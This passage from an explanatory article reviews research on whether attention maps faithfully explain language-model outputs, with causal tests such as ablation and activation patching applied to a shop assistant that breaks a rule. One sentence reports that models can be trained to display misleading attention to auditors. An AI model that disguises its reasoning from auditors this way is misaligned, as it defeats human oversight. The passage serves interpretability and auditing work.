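so even a large weight has little effect if its vector is close to the average. Suppose the classifier reads a single number from each vector. A token with a weight of 0.5 has the value 2.0, and the others average 1.8. The output is 1.9, and removing the token lowers it to 1.8. In another text, a token with a weight of only 0.1 has the value −3 and the others again average 1.8. The output is 1.32, and removing the token raises it by 0.48, nearly five times as large a change.

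Recurrent networks tend to produce similar vectors at different positions, according to work by Mohankumar and colleagues described in *The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020). When the vectors are similar, removing one attention weight can't change the output much.

Serrano and Smith next removed attention weights one at a time, in the order given by each of several rankings, until the predicted class changed. Ranking by attention often took fewer removals than a random order, but ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight usually took fewer still. In every model that mixed information between words before the attention layer, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking did. In models without such mixing, the attention ranking generally did as well as the gradient ranking or better.

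Some models changed their predicted class only after a large share of their inputs was removed, even though they attended to hundreds of words and most of the weights were tiny. An explanation that lists hundreds of words isn't much use to an auditor.

The advantage of gradients depends on the test. In *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021) removed the single top-ranked word from the text itself. Their models included BERT with an extra attention layer on top. With additive attention, which is common in recurrent models, removing the word ranked highest by attention changed the predicted class in 8.4% of cases, and removing the word ranked highest by gradient changed it in 8.2%. With dot-product attention, the kind transformers use, the figures were 5.4% and 6.9%. Ranking words by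 attention weight multiplied by gradient gave 11.7% with additive attention and 8.2% with dot-product attention.

### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the weak correlations as convincing. Their objections concern the alternative weights.

A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace disconnected the weights from those parameters and chose new weights for each text separately. The average film review in their data has 179 tokens, so the search could adjust 179 weights to match a single output number. The same freedom makes weights hard to identify from a head's output. Finding suitable weights for one review doesn't show that any trainable model would produce them, let alone do so for every review.

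Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that a second explanation doesn't refute the first. Suppose the repair shop's price list gives "90 dollars" on two lines, and a head copies the price from the upper one. If an experimenter moves the head's attention to the lower line, the assistant still writes "90". But in the original run the head copied the price from the upper line, so a map that highlighted that line was correct.

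This is a good defence when both highlighted places contain the relevant information, but it is harder to apply to "waste" and "was". If attention to "was" produces the same verdict, the vector at that position presumably contains information from elsewhere in the review. The map then shows which position the model used, but the word shown at that position is misleading.

Wiegreffe and Pinter ran four tests on BiLSTM classifiers. In the simplest, they trained models whose attention weights stayed equal for all tokens. On two news tasks, F1 fell only slightly, from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934. They dropped both tasks because, in their words, "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". One of the two was the baseball and hockey task, which had produced some of the lowest correlations in Jain and Wallace's study. On the other four tasks, F1 was 0.009 to 0.069 higher with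 learned attention.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained the same model from eight random starting points to see how much the attention weights vary when nothing else changes. The weights stayed fairly stable on short film-review sentences. On records that the model classed as not showing diabetes, they varied so much that the very different weights Jain and Wallace had found were less surprising.

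Another test used the attention weights as a guide for a simpler model that sees each word without its neighbours. If the weights mark informative words, they should help this model. For the last test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second model, an adversary, to copy the first model's predictions while attending differently. Its loss for each text was

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\Vert\, \alpha_b)$$

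where $a$ is the adversary, $b$ the original, KL another measure of difference between weights and $\lambda$ the reward for attending differently. This meets their own demand for alternative weights that a real model produces. The table gives F1 for the original model, for the adversary at $\lambda = 0.001$, and for the simpler model under three sets of weights.

| Task | Original | Adversary | Simple model, equal weights | Simple model, original's weights | Simple model, adversary's weights |
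|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.690 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.938 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Short film-review sentences | 0.831 | 0.815 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Full film reviews | 0.902 | 0.905 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped the simple model on every task, so the attention layer had learned something about which words are informative. On both kinds of film review, the simple model did worse with the adversary's weights than with equal weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as evidence that ordinary attention isn't arbitrary.

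On full film reviews, the adversary was as accurate as the original model, and its predictions differed from the original's by only 0.022 on average. Its attention differed by 0.615, which is close to the maximum. A model can therefore be trained to make nearly the same predictions with a very different attention map. The adversary attended to positions whose words barely help a model that reads each word alone, presumably because its vectors there carried information from other words. Large weights on informative words therefore don't prove that the model relied on those words.

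Adversaries were still harder to train than one would expect from Jain and Wallace's results. Weights chosen separately for each text could differ more from the original weights than any trained adversary's did, for a similar change in the predictions. On the diabetes task, pushing the attention this far from the original also reduced accuracy.

Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, doubt that the adversary test can show much. An adversary that must copy the original's predictions, including its mistakes, will tend to learn the same patterns and perhaps similar attention. The search could therefore fail even when alternatives exist. If it does find one, that may be another reasonable explanation rather than a misleading one, and the JSD can't distinguish the two.

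### What each side means by explanation

Jain and Wallace want an explanation to identify the words responsible for a prediction, and they assume that only one explanation, or a few very similar ones, can be right. Serrano and Smith also test faithfulness, but only for the inputs to the attention layer.

Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that some researchers use "explanation" for a plausible account of a decision, whether or not it is faithful. Several accounts can be plausible at once, so finding alternative weights doesn't undermine this kind of explanation. To test plausibility, researchers would have to ask people, which Jain and Wallace didn't do. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that if an explanation must be faithful, the weights should be close to unique. They conclude that the alternatives they found are a reason for caution in looking for one true, faithful account.

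The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter weakened the evidence against attention as an explanation, but they didn't provide comparable evidence that it is faithful. The repair shop needs a faithful explanation of the model it is running because it has to decide whether to reword the rule or filter the output. Knowing whether that model would still have written "90" with different attention weights matters more to the shop than knowing whether another training run could have produced different weights.

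Auditors have a further reason for caution when examining someone else's model, because models can be trained to display misleading attention. Pruthi and colleagues showed this in 2020, as Bastings and Filippova report.

### Attributing the output to the input

Bastings and Filippova see no good reason to use attention to find out which input words mattered. Attribution methods exist for this purpose and usually cover the whole computation from the words to the output, whereas an attention weight describes one step in the middle. Bastings and Filippova also cite a machine translation study in which attribution matched words with their translations better than attention did.

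Let $f$ be the score of the output being explained and $x_i$ the vector of word $i$. The simplest method is to take the gradient of $f$ with respect to $x_i$, but this measures only how sensitive the output is to the word. Multiplying the gradient by $x_i$ estimates how much the word contributed. For example, if $f = 3u + v$ with $u = 0.1$ and $v = 2$, the gradients for $u$ and $v$ are 3 and 1, but the contributions are 0.3 and 2.

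Gradients can miss a word that matters. Suppose a price in the rule and a price in the price list each suffice to make the model write "90", so that $f = \min(1, u + v)$ with $u = v = 1$. A small change to either input leaves $f$ at 1, so both gradients are zero. Occlusion, which removes one input at a time, also gives zero for both, since the other input is enough. Integrated gradients avoid this by averaging the gradients along a path from a neutral baseline $b$ to the real input:

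$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_{x_i} f\!\left(b + \tfrac{k}{m}(x-b)\right)\cdot (x_i - b_i)$$

With a baseline of zero, the gradient of each input is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the rest, so each input gets 0.5. The result depends on the baseline, which the user has to choose.

Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the output score among the inputs of each layer in turn, working back to the words. It needs separate rules for different kinds of layer.

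All these methods have weaknesses, several of which Bastings and Filippova acknowledge. A text with a missing word may be unlike anything in the training data, and the prediction may change for that reason alone. A list with one number per word also can't represent the joint effect of "not" and "price". Some methods have failed basic checks, too. Chaszczewicz describes a 2018 study of image classifiers by Adebayo and colleagues, who compared the attribution maps of properly trained models with those of models with random weights or random training labels. Only two of the methods they tested fully passed. The others produced maps that looked much the same even for a model that had learned nothing useful. (Later work found that the outcome also depends on the task and the model, so one failed check doesn't condemn a method everywhere.)

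The computation required is another obstacle to a per-token trace. Bastings and Filippova call a forward and a backward pass extremely efficient, which is true for a classifier that makes one prediction per text. A 500-token answer has 500 predictions to explain, and each needs its own backward pass. With occlusion, one replay pass can score all 500 output tokens, but removing the tokens of a 4,096-token prompt one at a time takes 4,096 passes.

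### Support or opposition

An attention weight is never negative, so it can't show whether a token made the output more or less likely. For the shop's rule, this means the weight can't distinguish priming from override.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often this misleads. For each input $x$ they took the token $x^*$ with the largest explanation weight $w(x^*)$, ignoring its sign, and removed it. They then computed the change in the model's confidence in its original answer $\hat y$:

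$$\Delta C = f(x)_{\hat y} - f(x \setminus x^*)_{\hat y}$$

If the explanation gives the token a positive weight, removing the token should lower confidence, so $\Delta C$ should be positive. A violation is a case where $w(x^*)$ and $\Delta C$ have opposite signs. These are the violation rates for sentiment in Yelp reviews, news topics and questions about images.

| Explanation | Yelp | AG News | VQA 2.0 |
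|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Attention weight × sign of its gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |
| Attention weight × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |

In roughly a third of cases, the most-attended token or image region made the model's answer less likely. The second row uses the same top token as the first and only adds a sign, which removes about a third to a half of the errors. Using the full gradient can also select a different token, one with a larger effect whose direction is easier to predict. Multiplying the weight by the length of the value vector performed about as badly as using the weight alone, because lengths, like weights, are never negative. The shop therefore can't determine from a trace of contribution lengths whether the rule made "90" less likely.

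The test counts any rise in confidence as a violation, however small, so 31% doesn't mean that attention was badly wrong in 31% of reviews. The test also somewhat favours gradients, because Liu and colleagues averaged over three ways of removing a token. One of them sets the token's attention weight to zero, and the gradient of that weight partly predicts the effect.

The tests included two transformers that answer questions about images. Explanations that did well on simpler models tended to do worse on these transformers. The violation rate of attention times gradient was 14 percentage points higher in the transformers, and adding layers to the simpler models also generally raised violation rates.

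### From one attention layer to many heads

The finding that a model can do without its attention weights doesn't carry over to transformers. A recurrent network moves information between words before the attention layer, so equal weights may affect its performance very little. In a transformer, information moves between positions only through the attention heads. Even among older models, the result depends on the task. Bastings and Filippova cite work by Vashishth and colleagues in which equal weights seriously damaged translation, while random weights barely affected text classification.

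The problem of mixing also applies to transformers. In this respect, a deep transformer layer is more like the BiLSTM than the word-by-word model, in which attention and gradients agreed well.

Finding alternative attention weights that leave the output unchanged is weaker evidence in a transformer. If an experimenter changes one head out of 1,024 and "90" stays as likely as before, other heads may have supplied the same information. If the experimenter searches over all heads at once, with a context of 4,096 tokens, they can adjust about 4 million weights for a single output token. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to 179 adjustable weights would then apply much more strongly.

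Changing a weight in an early layer also changes the inputs to later layers, and so the queries and keys from which they compute their own weights. Grimsley and colleagues argued in 2020 that attention can't be a causal explanation of a deep network because nobody can change it while holding everything else fixed. That claim seems too strong for Jain and Wallace's models, where only a classifier follows the attention layer. In a transformer, the experimenter must either let the later weights adjust or hold them at their original values, and the two choices test different things.

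Serrano and Smith warn that checking whether the decision changes is too crude a measure for a language model, because almost anything might change the top token. If the shop's assistant wrote "95" instead of "90", the token would be different but the reply would still break the rule. A better measure would be the total probability of all tokens that begin a price.

Tests that boosted or blocked attention showed that changing the attention weights in more recent language models can affect the output, but that doesn't make the original map a faithful explanation. In their January 2026 review, Kadem and Zheng recommend using attention maps to form hypotheses and then testing them by intervening on the heads.

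## Causal tests that can accompany a trace

The repair shop's trace shows an attention peak on "Do not name a price" at the step that produced "90". The override, priming and idle readings all fit that peak, so a reviewer has to rerun the step with something changed to tell them apart. The software replays the stored prompt followed by "The repair costs about", makes one change, and compares the next-token probabilities with those from an unchanged replay.

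The quantity to compare is the total probability $P$ of all tokens that begin a price, written as log-odds:

$$D = \ln\frac{P}{1-P}$$

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, favour the difference between two answers' logits, a measure closely related to $D$. The parts of a transformer add to logits, and adding 2 to an answer's logit may raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

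### Changing the rule

The simplest change is to replace the rule with a neutral sentence of the same length, so that later tokens keep their positions. Suppose $P$ is 0.95 with the rule in place, which makes $D$ about 2.9. If $P$ rises to 0.99 and $D$ to 4.6 without the rule, the rule was suppressing the price, which favours the override reading. If $P$ falls to 0.80 and $D$ to 1.4, the rule was promoting a price, which favours priming. If neither value changes, the result fits the idle reading, but "Do not" and "price" may instead have had opposite effects that cancelled out.

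Other wordings can separate those two effects. The table gives the result that each reading predicts.

| Sentence in place of the rule | Override | Priming | Idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Greet every customer politely" | price more likely | price less likely | no change |
| "Always name a price" | price more likely | little change | little change |
| "Describe only the work" | little change | price less likely | little change |

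The last sentence is also a different instruction, so a drop there could come from clearer wording rather than from leaving out the word "price". Rana recommends bans that don't name the forbidden word but hasn't tested them.

In the override case above, $P$ moves by only 0.04. Rana sorted his failures by probability and treated a drop of 0.1 or less as little change. Some failures in that group may therefore be overrides in which the forbidden word was already almost certain.

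His results also show that the same ban can raise a word's probability in one prompt and lower it in another. Among failures, the instruction raised the forbidden word's probability by an average of 0.41 where it was below 0.2 without the instruction, and lowered it by an average of 0.19 where it was 0.8 or more. The instruction also raised the word's probability in 12.8% of successes, compared with 27.2% of failures, so the reviewer should run the same test on replies that kept the rule.

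Testing only at "90" is too late, because almost every sensible continuation of "The repair costs about" is a price, whatever the prompt contains. The reviewer should repeat the test at "costs", where the model could still have written "takes". The reviewer should also let the model write whole answers under each wording, to include any effect the rule had on the earlier words.

Another easy test is to move or repeat the rule. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, prompts assign a word to a key, add filler text with a competing word, and then ask for the key's word. With 1,024 filler tokens, Qwen2.5-3B answered 0 of 400 prompts correctly. When the researchers restated the right assignment every 128 tokens, it answered 399 correctly. The model may still have retained the right word when it answered incorrectly. In a version with 256 filler tokens, a probe on the last layer recovered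 the right word in 74% of the cases where the model had chosen a wrong one, compared with about 2% expected by chance.

The experiment's design includes controls with irrelevant and wrong reminders, but the paper reports results only for the correct ones, so we don't know how much of the gain came from repeating the format. If the shop repeats its rule at the end of the prompt and violations fall, distance probably mattered. If violations rise, the second mention of "price" may be the cause.

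### Switching off a head

Changing the rule removes its influence by every route, whereas the peak in the trace shows only heads attending to the rule from the position of "about". To test the effect of this attention, the software sets selected heads' weights on the rule's tokens to zero in the pass that produced "90". If $D$ rises, those heads were helping to suppress the price, as the override reading implies. If $D$ falls, they were promoting it, which supports the priming reading. If $D$ stays the same, the attention may have had no effect.

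Zeroing a head's whole output is easier but tests something broader, because it also removes whatever the head read from a price list or the customer's question. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that zero has no special meaning for a model's internal values. They consider it slightly more principled to substitute the head's average output over a dataset.

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* gives an example from Gemma-2-2b-it. The prompt assigned several words to one key in turn and asked for the first. The margin was the right word's logit minus its competitor's. Switching off one head in layer 25 raised this margin by 0.51, while switching off another in layer 22 lowered it by 0.32, so the two heads had opposite effects.

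A null result is hard to interpret because other heads can take over. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes models in which a later attention layer increased its effect after the researchers knocked out an earlier one. Heimersheim and Nanda put the compensation in that work at about 70% of the lost effect. If a head adds 2 to the logits of price tokens and other heads replace 1.4 of that, removing the head lowers those logits by only 0.6.

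*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports tests of individual heads in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of text. Many heads in later layers had backups, but these compensated only partly, so removing a head usually still had a small effect. The reviewer can measure a head's full contribution to the recorded run by holding the other heads at their original values. Letting the other heads respond instead tests whether the answer depended on that head. The two tests can give different results because a head can contribute to an answer that the model would have produced without it.

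Testing heads one at a time can also miss a computation that several heads share. *Progress on Attention*, a preliminary update from Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, reports an experiment that replaced an attention layer with a large set of learned features. When each feature was restricted to a single head, the replacement needed two to four times as many active features to match the layer equally well. Testing groups of heads is therefore sensible, as long as the reviewer chooses the groups before looking at the result.

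### Copying values between runs

Activation patching avoids the artificial zero by using values that the model computed on another prompt. For the shop, the procedure is:

1. Replay the answer with a neutral sentence in place of the rule, and save the vectors at "about".
2. Replay it with the rule, but overwrite the vector at "about" after one layer with the saved one.
3. Record $D$, then repeat for the other layers.

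If $D$ rises, the overwritten vector was suppressing a price, which supports the override explanation. If $D$ falls, the vector was adding support for a price, which supports the priming explanation. If overwriting the vector doesn't change $D$ at any layer, the rule had no net effect at this step. The software tests attention more directly by copying only the heads' outputs.

Patching the vector after the last layer can't reveal anything new, because the model computes its logits from that vector alone. The patched run gives the neutral prompt's probabilities, which the reviewer already has. Patching is useful for finding the layer at which the difference first appears.

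Rana patched 250 prompts in this way. Restoring the vectors from the run without the instruction raised the forbidden word's probability by up to 0.38 in successes and lowered it by up to 0.15 in failures. Both effects came from the later layers, and patching any of the first 18 layers changed the probability by less than 0.01. Copying only one layer's attention output never changed the probability by more than 0.10, so no single layer's attention at that position accounted for most of the effect.

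The drop in failures, which Rana notes looks like evidence of priming, depends on his sample. He chose the patched prompts evenly across levels of initial probability, so the forbidden word started at a probability of 0.8 or more in only a fifth of the patched failures. It started that high in 70% of all his failures, and in those cases the instruction usually lowered its probability.

Copying neutral values into the run with the rule shows which values are necessary for the rule's effect, and copying the rule's values into the neutral run shows which are sufficient to produce it. If two heads each carry the ban and either is enough, replacing one head's output with its neutral value changes nothing, but inserting one head's output into the neutral run produces the full effect. If the ban needs both heads, replacing either output removes the effect, but inserting only one produces no effect.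 A reviewer who copies one head at a time in only one direction can therefore miss both heads.

The sign of a patching result is easy to misread. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, copying the last feed-forward output from a run with harmless filler into a run that gave a wrong answer reduced the right word's margin. This means the feed-forward output contributed less to that margin in the good run than in the bad one. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* concludes that late attention layers restore the right word and late feed-forward networks corrupt it, but this result doesn't show that the feed-forward network caused the mistake.

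A patching result also depends on the second prompt, because patching finds only what differs between the two prompts. If the shop uses "Do not name a date" as the second prompt, both runs contain a ban. The test could find heads that carry the topic of prices, but it would miss a head that carries "something is forbidden" regardless of topic. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that changing the metric or the way of corrupting the prompt can lead to different conclusions about the same model. It recommends corrupting the prompt by swapping tokens, and gives tentative evidence that some other corruptions push the model into states it wouldn't normally reach.

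### Removing the evidence for a claim

If the shop's prompt contains a price list, the reviewer can ask whether the list supports the assistant's claim. The audit in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* checks a model's written reasoning claim by claim, using the passages cited and the confidence stated for each claim. A second model, the verifier, estimates the probability that the text supports each claim, once with the full text ($p_1$) and once with the cited passages blanked out ($p_0$).

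The audit then compares how much information the stated confidence $o$ requires with how much the passages supply:

$$\mathrm{ReqBits} = \mathrm{KL}(o \,\Vert\, p_0), \qquad \mathrm{ObsBits} = \mathrm{KL}(p_1 \,\Vert\, p_0)$$

$$\mathrm{KL}(a \,\Vert\, b) = a\log_2\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\log_2\frac{1-a}{1-b}$$

Suppose the assistant claims with a confidence of 0.9 that a repair costs 120 dollars and cites the price list. The verifier gives the claim 0.8 with the list and 0.05 without it. The confidence then requires 3.4 bits and the list supplies 2.8, so the audit flags the claim. (The paper works out the first figure for the same probabilities as 3.2 bits, but its formula gives 3.4.)

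The experiments used a fixed target of 0.75 instead of the stated confidence. The first two rows below come from Mistral-7B on the key task, and the last comes from Llama-3.1-8B on QuALITY, a reading comprehension test.

| Task | Answers that passed | Accuracy if passed | Accuracy if flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys, 1,024 filler tokens | 54.8% | 100% | 97.0% |
| Keys, 2,048 filler tokens | 68.6% | 99.5% | 63.7% |
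| QuALITY | 21.1% | 83.3% | 61.5% |

Answers that passed the audit were correct more often than flagged answers in every case, but in the first row the audit flagged 45% of the answers, and nearly all of those were correct.

The blanked-out text has less influence on the verdict than the formulas suggest. KL grows as its first argument moves away from $p_0$, so if $p_1$ and the target are both above $p_0$, the claim passes exactly when $p_1$ reaches the target, whatever $p_0$ is. On QuALITY, $p_0$ averaged 0.036 when the verifier saw no evidence, so $p_1$ and the target were probably both above $p_0$ for most claims. An audit based on $p_1$ alone might have done about as well, but the paper doesn't include that comparison.

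Taken literally, the formula can also pass a claim that the evidence contradicts. With a target of 0.75, $p_0 = 0.5$ and $p_1 = 0.1$, the passages supply 0.53 bits and the target requires only 0.19. A usable version should also require $p_1 > p_0$.

All these probabilities come from the verifier. They show whether the cited text supports the claim, but not whether the writing model used that text. According to the paper, a model could write a valid-looking justification afterwards. To test its own assistant, the shop can blank out the price list, replay the answer, and see whether the assistant's own probability for "120" falls.

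### Why a head attended where it did

The tests so far show how attention affected the output. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) study what made a head attend to a particular token, with a method they call query-key attribution. The method uses a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that approximates each residual-stream vector as a sum of features. A feature is a direction that tends to be active on recognisable content, such as names of aunts and uncles.

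Before the softmax, a head's score for a pair of positions is a product of the two vectors with a matrix $W_{QK}$ between them. Replacing each vector with its features, $x_q \approx \sum_i a_i u_i$ and $x_k \approx \sum_j b_j u_j$, splits the score into interactions:

$$s = x_q W_{QK}\, x_k^{\top} = \sum_{i,j} a_i b_j \left(u_i W_{QK}\, u_j^{\top}\right) + \text{bias and error terms}$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the features' strengths. Suppose a head gives "price" a score of 4.0, and 3.2 of that comes from the interaction between the feature "an amount comes next" at "about" and the feature "talk of prices" at "price". The head then attended to the rule mainly because of its topic. That fits priming, but the head could still have passed on the ban along with the topic, so the reviewer would have to test the head's output too.

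Kamath and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their earlier analysis of a multiple-choice question could show only that the model answered "B" because it attended to "B". With the new method, they found heads whose query features interacted with a "correct answer" feature at the right option. Moving that feature to another option changed the answer.

Some attention heads check whether two things fit together. When the model confirmed that a banana is yellow, "concordance" heads attended from "yellow" to "banana". When the prompt said "red" instead, "discordance" heads attended from "red" to "banana". Strengthening a "red" feature and weakening a "yellow" one in the heads' queries shifted attention between the two groups of heads and flipped the answer from "Yes" to "No", which is causal evidence, for this prompt, that these heads affect the answer.

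In another example, they had to change the inputs of roughly 3% to 10% of all heads. When they froze the attention of the other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many. They suspect those heads otherwise compensate.

Their method explains attention scores but not the weights that softmax produces from them. Softmax normalizes the scores across positions, so "price" can gain weight because another token's score fell, and the researchers still have to look for such effects by hand. Their examples leave out the influence of word order and distance. The features don't reproduce the vectors exactly, and in the multiple-choice case the resulting error terms hid how the model computed the correct answer. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* presents another way to split attention scores into readable parts.

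*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, May 2026) describes a tool of the same name that lets a researcher browse one head's behaviour over many texts. Its four case studies, also from Claude Haiku 3.5, show how misleading a single prompt can be. One early head, known for measuring line width at line breaks, also joined the pieces of long words and the two tokens of a year such as 1776. Its feature interactions suggested that it handled all years from 1000 to 1999, but when the researchers tested each year, it attended strongly only for those up to 1986.

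Another head tends to attend to things that don't belong together. The researchers wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, though one of the five was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country's token attended more to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities.

In an ordinary text about a trip to Zambia, the same head gave 0.87 of its attention from "Ivory" to an unrelated "a". Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced this to 0.08. An earlier head had written features for Zambia into the position of "a", but an attention map would label that position only as "a". Substituting each of the other 51 African countries gave a median of 0.27. This is above 0.08 but far below 0.87, so a mismatch between countries explains only part of the peak.

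Luger and colleagues only partly understand this head, and they can't yet give a general rule for another head that helps select answers. HeadVis examines one pair of positions at a time, so it can't show a rule such as "attend to A if present, otherwise to B". The researchers suspect that some computations are spread over several heads, but they have not yet confirmed an example in a real language model.

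### Training a model to use fewer links

Causal tests would be easier if each head read from fewer tokens. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, first released in December 2025, train an existing model further so that most attention links close completely. Each link gets a gate that is either 0 or 1:

$$g_{ij} \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}\big(\sigma(q_i \cdot k_j)\big), \qquad \text{new weight} = g_{ij} A_{ij}$$

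Training minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the model's prediction loss below a limit. The remaining attention weights don't have to sum to 1, so a head can stay inactive by closing all its gates instead of attending to a sink token.

| Model | Links still active | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 0.22% | 3.48 | 3.50 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.44% | 2.24 | 2.29 |

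Draye and colleagues describe this as no sacrifice in performance. OLMo-7B's loss rose by about 0.05, so the geometric mean of the probabilities it gives to the actual next token fell by about 5%. Its results on standard benchmarks stayed close to the original model's.

Explaining 90% of GPT-2's preference for the right letter in a copying task took 61 heads in the original model and 9 in the sparse version. Across several tasks, explaining the sparse models' behavior took 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5 to 97 times fewer links. Tracing how features influenced one another took minutes per prompt instead of several hours.

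But the sparse model is a different model, so an explanation of it may not apply to the reply that named a price if the shop runs the original. Running the sparse version would avoid this problem, because the trace and the tests would then concern the same system. The models saw texts of only 64 and 512 tokens in this training, and the researchers call for more work on tasks that need dense or long-range attention, which could include a shop assistant with a long system prompt.

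### From a flagged token to a diagnosis

The amount of computation a test needs depends on which positions it changes. A change at "about" doesn't affect earlier positions, so the software can reuse their stored keys and values. Switching off 1,024 heads one at a time then takes roughly as much computation as generating 1,024 more tokens. If every test reprocesses a context of 4,100 tokens, the model must process about 4.2 million tokens in total. Changing the rule always requires recomputing everything after it, but a reviewer needs to test only a few wordings.

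Reusing stored values in patching is risky because earlier patches may have altered them. This happened in the first version of Rana's paper and was one of several errors that led him to rerun every experiment.

Because traces take fewer resources than causal tests, a review could use traces to select cases and then examine those cases with causal tests. This is a proposal with no tested success rate. It borrows one principle from Heimersheim and Nanda, who advise starting with large parts of the model and moving to smaller ones.

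With the scorer and the violation rate from the earlier false-alarm example, 20,000 replies would produce 488 flags, and a person who reads the flagged replies would find 90 of the 100 real violations. The review could then proceed as follows:

1. Select cases by the constraint score, not by peaks of attention, which would leave out violations where the model barely attended to the rule. Add a random sample of unflagged replies, because the scorer missed ten violations.
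2. Match each violation with a similar reply that kept the rule. Before running any test, write down which change in $D$ would count for each reading.
3. Replay each case unchanged, in several batches, to see how much $D$ varies by itself. Smaller changes don't count.
4. Replay it with the three substitute sentences at "costs" and at the price. For 90 violations and 90 matched replies, one position takes 540 passes in addition to the unchanged replays.
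5. Patch layers, then heads, only where the answer would change the repair.

The shop may never need the last step. It can reword the rule if most violations seem to come from priming, or filter the finished text if most seem to come from override. Either way, it should test the fix on new conversations, because replays use sentences the model had already begun under the old rule. If the assistant names prices just as often under the new wording, the diagnosis was wrong or the new wording has a problem of its own.

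## How people read token scores and attention maps

To find the 90 real violations among 488 flagged replies, a reader must judge every reply correctly, and the marks on the screen can affect that judgement. A display might make readers trust the assistant more, work faster or catch more errors, but one of these effects doesn't imply the others. For example, readers who accept more answers because of a display may be accepting more wrong ones.

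### Which tokens to highlight

Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, asked 30 programmers at a large technology company to correct three short Python programs that OpenAI's Codex model had written. Each programmer corrected one program without highlights, one with highlights on tokens that Codex had generated with low probability, and one with highlights on tokens that people were likely to edit.

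The edit highlights came from nine other programmers, who had corrected the same Codex output earlier. Six of them corrected each program, and the researchers highlighted a token if at least four had changed it. The researchers set the thresholds so that both methods highlighted about the same amount of text, 205 characters for low probability and 203 for likely edits.

| Average result | No highlights | Low probability | Likely edits |
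|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per program, limit of 10 | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| Unit tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Rating of the highlights, 1 to 7 | none | 2.9 | 3.9 |

Programmers were significantly faster with edit highlights than with probability highlights (p = 0.003), but the difference between edit highlights and no highlights was only marginally significant (p = 0.066). Probability highlights had no detectable benefit over no highlights. The time limit may hide part of the effect of edit highlights, because 44% of programmers ran out of time with them, compared with 70% in each of the other two conditions. The differences in tests passed weren't significant, so the study is evidence about speed more than accuracy.

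Both methods marked the same amount of text, so the difference between them must come from which tokens they marked. A low probability means that Codex had other plausible options, many of them harmless. For instance, it can name a new variable in a dozen ways, so the name gets highlighted even though nothing is wrong with it. In one program, the probability method marked correct words such as "class" and "return". The edit method marked a single "0", and deleting it was enough for the program to pass the tests.

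The programmers changed 65% of the tokens with edit highlights, and 47% of those same tokens when there were no highlights. For the probability highlights, the figures were 26% and 23%. Highlighting a token therefore made the programmers more likely to change it mainly when it needed changing.

The edit highlights were close to an answer key because they came from corrections to the same three programs. Vasconcelos and colleagues call this a best case. A general edit model would be less accurate and would not learn to mark errors that programmers usually overlook.

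In the repair shop's trace, "90" had a probability of 0.42. That is below the study's cutoff of 0.694, so it would be highlighted, but a harmless choice between "costs" and "takes" might be too. A constraint score estimates whether something is wrong, which is closer to the edit model's purpose. It is probably the better score to highlight, although this study didn't test one.

### More agreement, same accuracy

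A larger study, *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), found that highlights can make people agree with a model more often without making their answers more accurate. The 192 participants answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. For each question, they saw an answer from GPT-4o mini, which was wrong on four of the eight, and could check links or search the web before deciding. One group saw no uncertainty information. Another saw each word shaded red, with darker red for words with a lower generation probability.

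People who saw the shaded words gave the same answer as the model 73.0% of the time, compared with 67.4% for people who saw no uncertainty information. Accuracy was about the same in the two groups, at 64.8% with the shading and 65.7% without it. The shading didn't significantly change how long people took, and those who saw it didn't report more confidence in the model.

Accuracy stayed flat because agreement rose for right and wrong answers alike:

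| | Agreement when the model was right | Agreement when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty shown | 82.7% | 51.7% |
| Words shaded by probability | 88.6% | 57.3% |

(A table in the paper gives somewhat different figures and a larger rise for wrong answers, from 47.2% to 58.3%.) Because half the answers are wrong, the extra correct decisions and the extra mistakes cancel out.

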